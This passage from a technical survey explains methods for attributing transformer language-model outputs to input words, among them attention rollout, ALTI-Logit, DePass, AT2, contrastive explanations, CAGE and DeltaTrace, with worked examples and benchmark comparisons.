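CP-LRP's 0.52 is therefore good evidence only of how well a single backward pass predicts the effect of masking one word in a short text.

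## Attention and the flow of information between words

Attention weights look like attributions because they give each token a share of the attention. The model computes them during its forward pass, so using them takes no extra computation. Researchers have often displayed them as heat maps of which tokens a model attended to.

To treat a weight as a word's share in the prediction, we have to assume three things:

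- A high weight means that the head took a lot of information from that position.
- The vector at a word's position still represents that word.
- The model used the information it took.

### Short vectors with high weights

An attention head adds up vectors, and the weight is only one of the two factors that determine how much each vector adds. Position $i$ receives

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

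where $f$ multiplies the vector at position $j$ by the head's value matrix and output matrix. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 but its $f(x_j)$ has a length of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a length of 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. The token with a ninth of the weight contributes more than five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score each token by the length of its weighted vector, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. They applied this to the smaller BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many heads give a very high weight to the separator token, which marks the end of each text segment, but that changing this weight hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the separator's unweighted vector, $f(x_j)$, tends to be shorter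 when its weight is higher (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel. A softmax has to distribute a total weight of 1 even if a head has nothing useful to collect, and weight placed on a token with a very short vector adds little to the head's output.

For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and length was only −0.06. The lengths are typically within about 22 per cent of a head's average, so the example with 0.1 and 5 is extreme. The correction matters most for separators, punctuation and very common words, which have short vectors in BERT.

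Norm-based scores can also mislead, because the vectors they measure can cancel. If three tokens contribute (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1), the head's output is (0, 1). The scores are 4, 4 and 1, so the token that supplied the whole output ranks last.

### Positions that no longer stand for one word

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "acting" contains information from every token that this position attended to. An attention weight on that position in layer 8 therefore applies to a mixture of information from different tokens, even though the heat map labels it only as "acting".

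Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. Rollout averages the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer. It then mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$, to account for the block adding its output to the vector already there, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

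$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

For example, a model might have two layers and three input tokens: the classification token, "acting" and "superb". In the first layer, "acting" attends only to "superb", while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to "acting". The last layer's weights alone give "acting" 1 and "superb" 0. Rollout assigns half the classification token's weight to its own position and half to the position of "acting", which after the first layer counts as half "acting" and half "superb". The result is 0.5 for the classification token and 0.25 for each of the two words.

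Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) says it requires too much computation to evaluate on large language models.

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that both methods agree better with gradient-based importance scores than raw attention does. But rollout still ignores vector lengths, skips the feed-forward blocks, and uses a half-and-half mixture by convention rather than measuring the proportions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's vectors evolve.

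Rollout's scores also don't depend on which output we want to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The capital of France is". Rollout assigns 0.35 to the marker at the start of the text and 0.13 to each of the five words, whether the continuation is "Paris" or "known". The scores therefore don't show that "France" matters more than "of" for predicting "Paris".

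*AtMan* tested rollout on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by checking whether its scores picked out the passage with the answer. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s method, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which was designed for classifiers such as BERT, because *AtMan* used a model that generates text. But rollout also did badly on BERT classifiers in a comparison by You and colleagues.

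### Whether the model used what it attended to

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a long dispute. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes its experiments and replies to them. Jain and Wallace's main conclusions concern LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. The layer gives each position a weight, adds up the weighted vectors, and passes the sum to a classifier.

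Jain and Wallace ran two kinds of test on eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. They first compared the attention weights with gradient scores and leave-one-out. The weights correlated only weakly with either, although gradients and leave-one-out correlated well with each other. They then changed only the attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights at random, and for each text they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and usually found some. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

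For example, suppose "superb" and "wonderful" both have a value of 3. The weighted sum is 3 whether their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. As in the earlier redundancy example, being able to move weight between the words shows that they are interchangeable, but not that the model ignored its weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative attention weights. They argue that a model's attention component is trained together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand don't belong to any model that training could have produced. The IMDB reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces each review to one number, so it would be surprising if no other set of weights gave the same result. They also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

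They ran four experiments of their own. In the simplest, they retrained the models with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On the two news datasets, this lowered F1 (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01, so attention contributed almost nothing there and its weights couldn't explain much. F1 fell most on Diabetes, a set of hospital discharge summaries, from 0.775 to 0.706.

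They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For SST film reviews, the attention weights barely changed between models. For Diabetes, the weights on texts without the diagnosis varied a lot even though nobody was trying to alter them, which makes the altered weights in Jain and Wallace's test look less remarkable.

In the third experiment, they trained a new adversary for each dataset. Each adversary was a complete model, rewarded during training for matching the original model's predictions with different attention weights. The training produced such models, though their weights were less extreme than those found separately for each text. In the last experiment, they tested whether attention weights are useful to another classifier. They gave a fixed set of weights for each text to a simple network that processes each word without its context, then measured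 how well the network learned the task.

| F1 of the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped on every dataset, so they evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were worse on three of the four datasets and just as good on the fourth, Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversary's weights are not an equally good explanation.

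The table also shows that the adversary for IMDB, a trained model with predictions close to the original's, has weights that are a worse guide than no weights at all. Someone who receives a model and its heat maps can't tell from the maps alone whether the model is like the original or like the adversary. A word can also be useful to a second classifier even if the first didn't rely on it. Denil and colleagues' test of selected sentences had the same gap.

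The exchange settled less than its two titles suggest. It showed that the existence of alternative weights proves little and that trained weights are not arbitrary. It did not overturn the finding that, on these models, the weights don't track the effect of removing a word. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a removal test by Serrano and Smith that is consistent with that finding, in which combining a weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods exist for scoring input words.

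Newer experiments on transformers give direct examples of models attending to words without using them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model instructed not to say a certain word. When the model was very likely to say the word anyway, its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether it obeyed or failed. Its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These are averages over heads, so a difference in a few heads might not show up.

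Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, identified individual attention heads that locate the answer when a model copies it from a document. When the model instead answered from what it had memorised in training, those heads still attended strongly to the answer in the document.

### ALTI-Logit: splitting up the logit

A method has to follow the attended information to the output to find out what it did. Part of this is easy in transformers, because every block adds its result to the vector already at a position. In models such as GPT-2, the final vector is the last token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks at that position. The logit is a dot product with this vector, so it splits into one term per block.

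ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from this sum. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains that the method, like CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps as constants. It then splits each attention block's term into one part for every position the block drew on.

Those positions hold mixtures of words, so ALTI-Logit traces them back to individual words with ALTI, an earlier method by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022). Like rollout, ALTI builds a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices to get the make-up of each position. Its matrices contain each transformed vector's contribution to the attention block's output, instead of attention weights alone. Suppose an attention block adds 2.0 to the logit through the position of "acting", and the vector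 there is 70 per cent "acting" and 30 per cent "superb". ALTI-Logit then credits 1.4 to "acting" and 0.6 to "superb".

It doesn't divide the feed-forward terms in this way. The full decomposition is

$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l \tilde{R}^{(l)} = \text{logit}$$

where $R_t$ is the score of word $t$ and $\tilde{R}^{(l)}$ is what the feed-forward block in layer $l$ added at the last position. If the feed-forward blocks add 3.0 to a logit of 5.0, the words share only the other 2.0. In the redundancy example, with the cap computed by a feed-forward neuron, the neuron's output of 1 stays with its layer and neither word gets any of it.

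*A Close Look* compared ALTI-Logit with other methods on 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The methods explained the difference between the two forms' logits, and the verb's subject counted as the right answer. In this table, a method scores 1 for a sentence if it ranks the subject first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
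|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, and *A Close Look* has no explanation for the difference. In some of the Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the marker at the start of the text as well as to the subject. The test checks scores against grammar rather than against the model's behaviour, though a model that reliably picks the right verb form must use the subject somehow. The results suggest that testing on one family of models is not enough to choose a method.

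### DePass: carrying every word through every layer

Hong and colleagues' method, DePass, also traces information through the feed-forward blocks. It runs the forward pass with the vector at every position divided into one component for each input token. At the start, the "superb" component at the position of "superb" is that word's embedding, and the other components there are zero. The components then go through the layers in parallel, and at every stage the components at each position add up to the model's actual vector there.

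Normalisation multiplies every component by the same factor, which DePass takes from the original run. Attention uses the original weights, so each head simply adds up weighted components. In a feed-forward block, neuron $k$ produces one number, $m_k$, from the dot product of its input weights with the vector. DePass takes the same dot product with each component, $a_{t,k}$ for token $t$, and divides $m_k$ with a softmax:

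$$\text{share of token } t = \frac{e^{a_{t,k}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{a_{t',k}}}\; m_k$$

After the last layer, each input word's score is the dot product of its component with the output vector of the predicted token, and the scores add up to that token's logit. For "The capital of France is" and the continuation "Paris", the scores are 8.94 for "capital", 5.06 for "France", and between −0.30 and 1.20 for the rest. For the continuation "known", "France" scores only 1.80.

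If a single neuron computes the redundancy example, the dot products are 2 and 1, and the softmax divides the output into shares of 0.73 and 0.27. These are close to the 2/3 and 1/3 that integrated gradients gives. But the softmax breaks the dummy axiom, because it gives a positive share even to a token whose dot product is zero ($e^0 = 1$). With one irrelevant word added, the shares become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With ten added, the irrelevant words together receive about half of the neuron's output.

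The rule also makes the scores depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the three pieces of the surname "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, a total of 6.05. When DePass treats the surname as one component from the start, the surname scores 4.12, and the difference is added to the scores of the other words.

Hong and colleagues admit that the softmax is a heuristic. To test it, they removed the top-scoring tenth of the tokens from factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by 81 per cent with the softmax rule, but by only 59 per cent with a rule that divides each neuron's output in proportion to the tokens' contributions and so assigns no credit to irrelevant words. This is decent evidence that the softmax rule finds important words on short prompts. The test doesn't cover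 long documents, which contain far more irrelevant tokens.

On several Llama and Qwen models, removing DePass's top-scoring tokens also lowered the probability more than removing those chosen by gradient × input, integrated gradients, average attention or rollout. When the experimenters kept only the top-scoring tokens, DePass did about as well as the other methods, though the attention-based ones did slightly better. The comparison didn't include ALTI-Logit or any version of LRP, the methods most similar to DePass.

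Like CP-LRP, DePass keeps the attention weights constant, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. It also gives (0, 6) in the gate example. Extending it to queries and keys would take a lot of computation. Each query and each key would be a sum of one component per token, so the attention score between them would have a term for every pair of tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, every score in every head would have 10,000 terms.

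### AT2: learning which heads to trust

A cheaper approach is to go back to the attention weights and find out which heads are worth reading. Basu and colleagues found that a single well-chosen head can identify the passage that a model copied its answer from. They chose it by copying activations from a run on a corrupted text into a normal run, and measuring which heads affected the answer most. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use all the heads and learn how much each should count. In their method, AT2, a token's score is

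$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_i^{(l,h)}$$

where $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to token $i$ while the model writes its answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. There is one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ per head, and it stays the same for every text. Suppose one head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average favours the second token, 0.55 to 0.45. If the coefficients are 2 and 0.1, the scores are 1.61 and 0.49, and the first token wins clearly.

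The coefficients come from removal experiments. For each training text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide a random half or so of the tokens (each with probability 1/2) and record the probability $p$ that the model still assigns to its original answer. They repeat this 32 times with different tokens hidden. The sum of the visible tokens' scores should be high when $p$ is high, so training minimises the negative correlation between the two:

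$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\text{corr}_k\left(\sum_i v_i^{(k)} \tau_i,\ \ \log \frac{p^{(k)}}{1 - p^{(k)}}\right)$$

Here $v_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible in trial $k$ and 0 if it isn't. The loss is averaged over texts. A correlation doesn't change if we double all the scores, so AT2 scores have no natural unit and don't add up to the output.

Hiding many tokens at once gives a better target than leave-one-out when words can replace each other. In the redundancy example, the output is 1 if either word is visible and 0 if both are hidden. A linear model fitted to the four possible cases assigns 0.5 to each word, and one fitted to the gate example assigns 3 to each input. These values are the same as SHAP's.

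Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with this kind of linear fit, made separately for each answer using 32 to 256 removal trials. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five top-scoring sources, which were single tokens or whole sentences. They also checked how well the scores predicted the ranking of new random removals. In the tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini wrote summaries and answers based on documents, and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning.

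AT2 performed about as well as the separate fits, even when those used many trials, and consistently beat both gradient norms and the plain average of all heads. The average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked. Coefficients learned from general instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. These results partly answer the old objection to attention by showing that some heads' weights predict the effect of removing text, though averaging over all heads can obscure this.

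Once AT2's coefficients have been learned, it takes much less computation than a separate fit for each answer, which needs at least 32 forward passes to reach similar quality. On Llama 3.1, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights because the software hadn't stored them. Training it on 2,000 texts with 32 trials each takes about 64,000 forward passes, so compared with 32-pass fits, it saves computation overall after roughly 2,000 answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to cut irrelevant passages from prompts, which improved the model's answers.

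AT2 is trained and tested on the effects of removing parts of the input, so its results show that it predicts those effects well, but not that it measures a word's contribution in any other sense. Its scores are sums over tokens, so they can't represent a pair of words that matters only jointly. The model also computes its attention weights before the next token is chosen. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, and AT2's scores for a one-token answer are the same whichever word it outputs.

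## Which output is being explained: attribution for generated text

A film-review classifier makes one decision per review, while a language model makes one per token, each time assigning a logit to every token in its vocabulary. To explain the model's answer, we have to choose which number to attribute to the input, and that choice can change which words receive credit.

### Logits, probabilities and whole answers

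Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each logit is a plain sum of contributions from the five words:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| "is" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Difference | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

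Of the input words, "cabinet" contributes most to the logit for "are", because a verb is likely after it. But it contributes even more to the logit for "is". "Keys" makes the model give "are" a higher logit than "is", and only the last row shows this.

Logits also have an arbitrary zero point. A word that raises every logit by 5 gets a score of 5 whichever token we explain, although the softmax leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Explaining the log-probability of a token $t$ avoids this problem, because its gradient is

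$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla \ell_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla \ell_k$$

where $\ell_k$ is the logit of token $k$. The second term is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, so anything that raises them all equally cancels out.

If "are" and "is" were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, "are" would have a probability of 0.73. Gradient × input for its log-probability would then give 0.40 to "keys" and −0.13 to "cabinet", which are the differences in the table multiplied by 0.27, the probability of "is". If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.99, the factor would be only 0.01. Gradient scores can therefore be small because the model was confident, even if the words were important. Using the probability instead of its logarithm multiplies all the scores by $p_t$, which doesn't change their ranking.

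A single token is often the wrong thing to explain. If a model answers "About 40 km", an attribution for the first token shows only why it hedged. The log-probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is one number, so gradient × input still takes only one backward pass. Other methods explain each token of the answer separately and combine the results. Pramanik and colleagues do this for HETA, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Huang and Chan (2026) propose Grad-ELLM in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. It combines gradients with attention to explain each token's logit, then aggregates the scores over the answer. *Jacobian Scopes* can explain a whole predicted distribution without choosing a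 token.

### Why "are" and not "is"

Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits, one for the target (the token the model chose) and one for the foil (a token it might have chosen instead). Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced it for language models. The contrastive version of gradient × input for word $i$ is

$$(\nabla_{e_i} \ell_{\text{target}} - \nabla_{e_i} \ell_{\text{foil}}) \cdot e_i$$

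Subtracting the ordinary scores for the two tokens gives the same result. For the gradient norm, though, the result depends on whether we subtract before taking the norm, as Yin and Neubig do, or after. If a word's gradient is (3, 4) for "are" and (−3, −4) for "is", both norms are 5 and their difference is 0, but the difference between the gradients is (6, 8), whose norm is 10.

Their main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input gave the highest score to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't favour "barking" over other such verbs. With "crying" as the foil, the word that favoured "barking" was "dog", and with "walking" as the foil, it was "stop".

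A wider test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A parser identified the word that determines which is correct, here "sketch". On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked this word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. The improvement was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the verb. This fits the idea that ordinary scores mostly reflect which continuations the nearest words rule out.

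They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient × input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. When the model had chosen the wrong word, contrastive explanations raised accuracy only from 48 to 52 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. The method is evidently much better at finding grammatical evidence than at helping people anticipate the model's mistakes.

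Contrastive explanations can also show which alternatives a model does not predict for similar reasons. Yin and Neubig explained why a model predicted common words instead of each of 10,000 foils, then grouped the foils with similar explanations. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". The nearest neighbours of "she" in GPT-2's embedding space were pronouns of mixed gender, so the explanations showed a gender distinction that the embeddings alone did not.

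Later work on language models often uses contrasts. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the subtraction to ALTI-Logit. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses contrastive versions of all six methods it compares. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) recommends fixing both tokens before an experiment changes the input. If the foil is always the strongest rival, a different token can become the foil during the experiment, and the choice of score then causes a kink in the measured difference.

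### Finding a usable foil

Most mistakes in real use lack the obvious foil that a grammatical error has. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP on logit differences to try to explain why small Qwen3 models failed on four benchmarks. The target was the first token at which an answer went wrong, and the foil had to lead to a correct answer when substituted for it. The two tokens' logits also had to differ by more than 1. They found such a pair for 41 per cent of the failures in mathematics, but only 17 to 21 per cent of those in instruction following, coding and tasks for software agents.

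Where they found a pair, the scores were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, used a comma anyway. The word "commas" should have counted against that comma. Its score did not show this in the smallest model, but clearly did in the version with 4 billion weights. The researchers identified such patterns by inspecting heat maps, so they may have read too much into them. A stronger result is that masking the top-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to make the model avoid its error.

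Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one case, the model had to give the next digit of $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ and wrote "0" instead of "1". Every relevant number is in the text, so a list of word scores can't show where the calculation went wrong.

### Influence through the model's own words

Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Consider this problem and solution:

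- P1: A box holds 4 pens.
- P2: Tom has 3 boxes.
- P3: He gives away 2 pens.
- G1: 4 × 3 = 12.
- G2: 12 − 2 = 10.
- G3: The answer is 10.

The prompt consists of three facts, P1 to P3, and the model generated G1 to G3. When the model writes G3, it can copy the 10 from G2. Attributing G3 to the prompt alone then gives low scores to all three facts, because they influenced G3 through generated text that the attribution leaves out.

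Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each piece of generated text depends on everything before it. It then replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum, so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. For the pens, the result might be:

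| Influence on | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| G2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| G3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

These numbers are the edge weights of a graph. To find the influence of P1 on G3, we multiply the weights along each path from P1 to G3 and add the products. The path through G1 and G2 gives 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.24, the path through G1 alone gives 0.05, and the path through G2 alone gives 0.04, for a total of 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.27 for P2 and 0.40 for P3. The direct scores for P1, P2 and P3 were 0, 0 and 0.10.

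If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences, with rows of zeros for the prompt, a single formula covers all the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A^2$ contains the paths with one intermediate stop, $A^3$ those with two, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because text can only influence what comes later.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods, including integrated gradients and sentence removal. They deleted prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. Two of the test sets were MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps, and Facts, in which a model must repeat some of the statements in its prompt. On these, CAGE beat the direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion weights. It also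 beat them in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic problems, by 16 per cent on average.

The 40 comparisons are not independent, because they include two measures computed from the same deletions. Some wins were tiny (0.184 against 0.185 in one case), while others were substantial (0.230 against 0.305, where lower is better). But the results favored including the intermediate text so consistently that it almost certainly helps.

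The paper's abstract reports a higher average gain, 40 per cent, on a different measure for the arithmetic problems. This measure is the proportion of relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on it, but the measure is weak. In one of the paper's examples, where relevant sentences alternate with distractors, an explanation that gave every sentence the same score would be rated perfect.

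The graph also rests on strong assumptions. Because every row adds up to 1, the prompt always receives full credit, even if the model recalled a fact from its training. Multiplying along a path assumes that G2 drew on G1's sources in the same proportions as G1 did. If G1 states Tom's age and address but G2 uses only the address, the sentence that supplied his age still gets credit. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. CAGE also discards negative scores, which represent opposing evidence, and keeping them generally made the results worse in their tests.

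Tracing backward matters even more in long exchanges with software agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) follows each of the assistant's intermediate turns back to the turns it drew on. On TauBench, a set of agent conversations, this raised the share of true sources found by scores based on average attention and AT2 from 18 to 87 per cent, averaged over models. For scores based only on text similarity, which use no model internals, the share rose from 40 to 77 per cent. Much of the benefit must therefore come from following the conversation step by step, whichever scores are used.

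### Explaining the reasoning and the answer together

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the reasoning as part of the output and attributes the log-probability of the whole response. P1 then gets credit for helping to produce G1, so there is no need to trace P1's influence on G3 through the graph. However, the scores no longer separate what determined the answer from what determined the rest of the text. A prompt sentence that set off a long digression could score higher than the fact the answer depended on.

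DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which the end-of-sequence token replaces the words to be explained. Like DeepLIFT, it then passes the difference backward using slopes between the two runs. Unlike the rescale rule, it also covers products, such as those in attention. For a product, it multiplies the change in each factor by the other factor's average over the two runs. The scores always satisfy completeness. In the gate example with a zero baseline, the averages are 1 and 1.5, so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. In the redundancy example, they are (2/3, 1/3).

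On Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods in a deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace, which traces influence back through the response recursively, did best on the other three. The test favours DeltaTrace because it masks words with the same token that DeltaTrace uses and scores the same full response that DeltaTrace decomposes. Liang and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked sentences included all the evidence for questions from HotpotQA. They did for 85.4 per cent of the questions with DeltaTrace, 75.0 per cent with FlashTrace and 87.5 per cent with AttnLRP. The comparison didn't include CAGE.

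### Graphs of internal features

"Attribution graph" has another meaning in work on circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The nodes of a CAGE graph are pieces of text, whereas those in circuit tracing are features, patterns of activity inside the model that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built such a feature graph for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Their auxiliary network, a transcoder, learned to reproduce the model's internal signals using as few features as possible. Another language model then labelled each feature based on the tokens that activated it most.

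For "The capital of France is", the word scores ranked "France" highest. The feature graph showed "article usage" and country-related features in the early layers, and "Geographical knowledge" in the late ones. Unlike word scores, the graph describes the steps between input and output. In this example its labels are too general to add much to the finding that "France" mattered, but features that represented parts of a calculation could help explain the arithmetic errors that word scores could not.

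The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so it omits whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The feature labels are also guesses. Eidt and Feldhus found that switching off the features in the graph changed the output far more than switching off random ones, which supports the choice of features but not their labels. Tan and colleagues object that the method needs a new transcoder for each model, a lot of computation and an expert to read the result, and that researchers usually apply it only to short prompts.

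Tan and colleagues therefore built graphs without a transcoder. Each node is the model's vector at one position after one layer, and the edges come from LRP. In one failure, the model should have begun its reply with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First". The word scores showed strong evidence for both outputs. In the graph, the evidence for the brackets became stronger than the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but contributions in layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" ahead again. The graph shows which layers determined the output but not what they computed.

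A feature graph may be no harder to use than a heat map. Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 computer science students to rate both, each with a written explanation, and the students rated the heat map page lower. Its median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5. Such ratings don't measure faithfulness, however.

### Costs and tools

The amount of computation depends on how many outputs we want to explain. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the prompt and answer together contain 60 sentences.

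| | Whole answer as one number | Each answer token separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 backward pass | 1,000 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, 20 points | 20 backward passes | 20,000 backward passes |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 61 forward passes | 61 forward passes |

Gradients take less computation than removal for a single output, but removal can take less for a full graph like CAGE's. Each forward pass returns the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, while each output needs its own backward pass. Grouping the tokens of a sentence into one output reduces the number of backward passes. Tan and colleagues also process several outputs in one batch, which uses the graphics card more efficiently.

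Memory is the other limit. Tan and colleagues' agent tasks had inputs of 12,374 tokens on average, so the attention matrix of a single head has about 153 million entries. Liang and colleagues recompute these matrices in small blocks instead of storing them, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, although the arithmetic in attention still grows with its square. In a test on 16 examples, DeltaTrace took about 0.7 seconds per example and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory.

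Scoring internal components can be fast too. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) score input tokens, attention heads and neurons for one target token with one forward and one backward pass. On three datasets, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, their method identified important input tokens better than integrated gradients and DePass. They didn't compare these input scores with AttnLRP's, even though their method borrows AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax.

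Two open-source Python libraries cover many of the standard methods. Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* uses it for integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. Inseq specialises in generated text and returns a table with a score for each pair of input and output tokens. Eidt and Feldhus used it to compute gradient scores, integrated gradients and removal scores for OLMo-2. They also had a vision-language model describe heat maps of the scores in prose, and 23 of the 204 factual claims in its descriptions failed an automated check against the scores.

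## What makes an attribution faithful, and how this is tested

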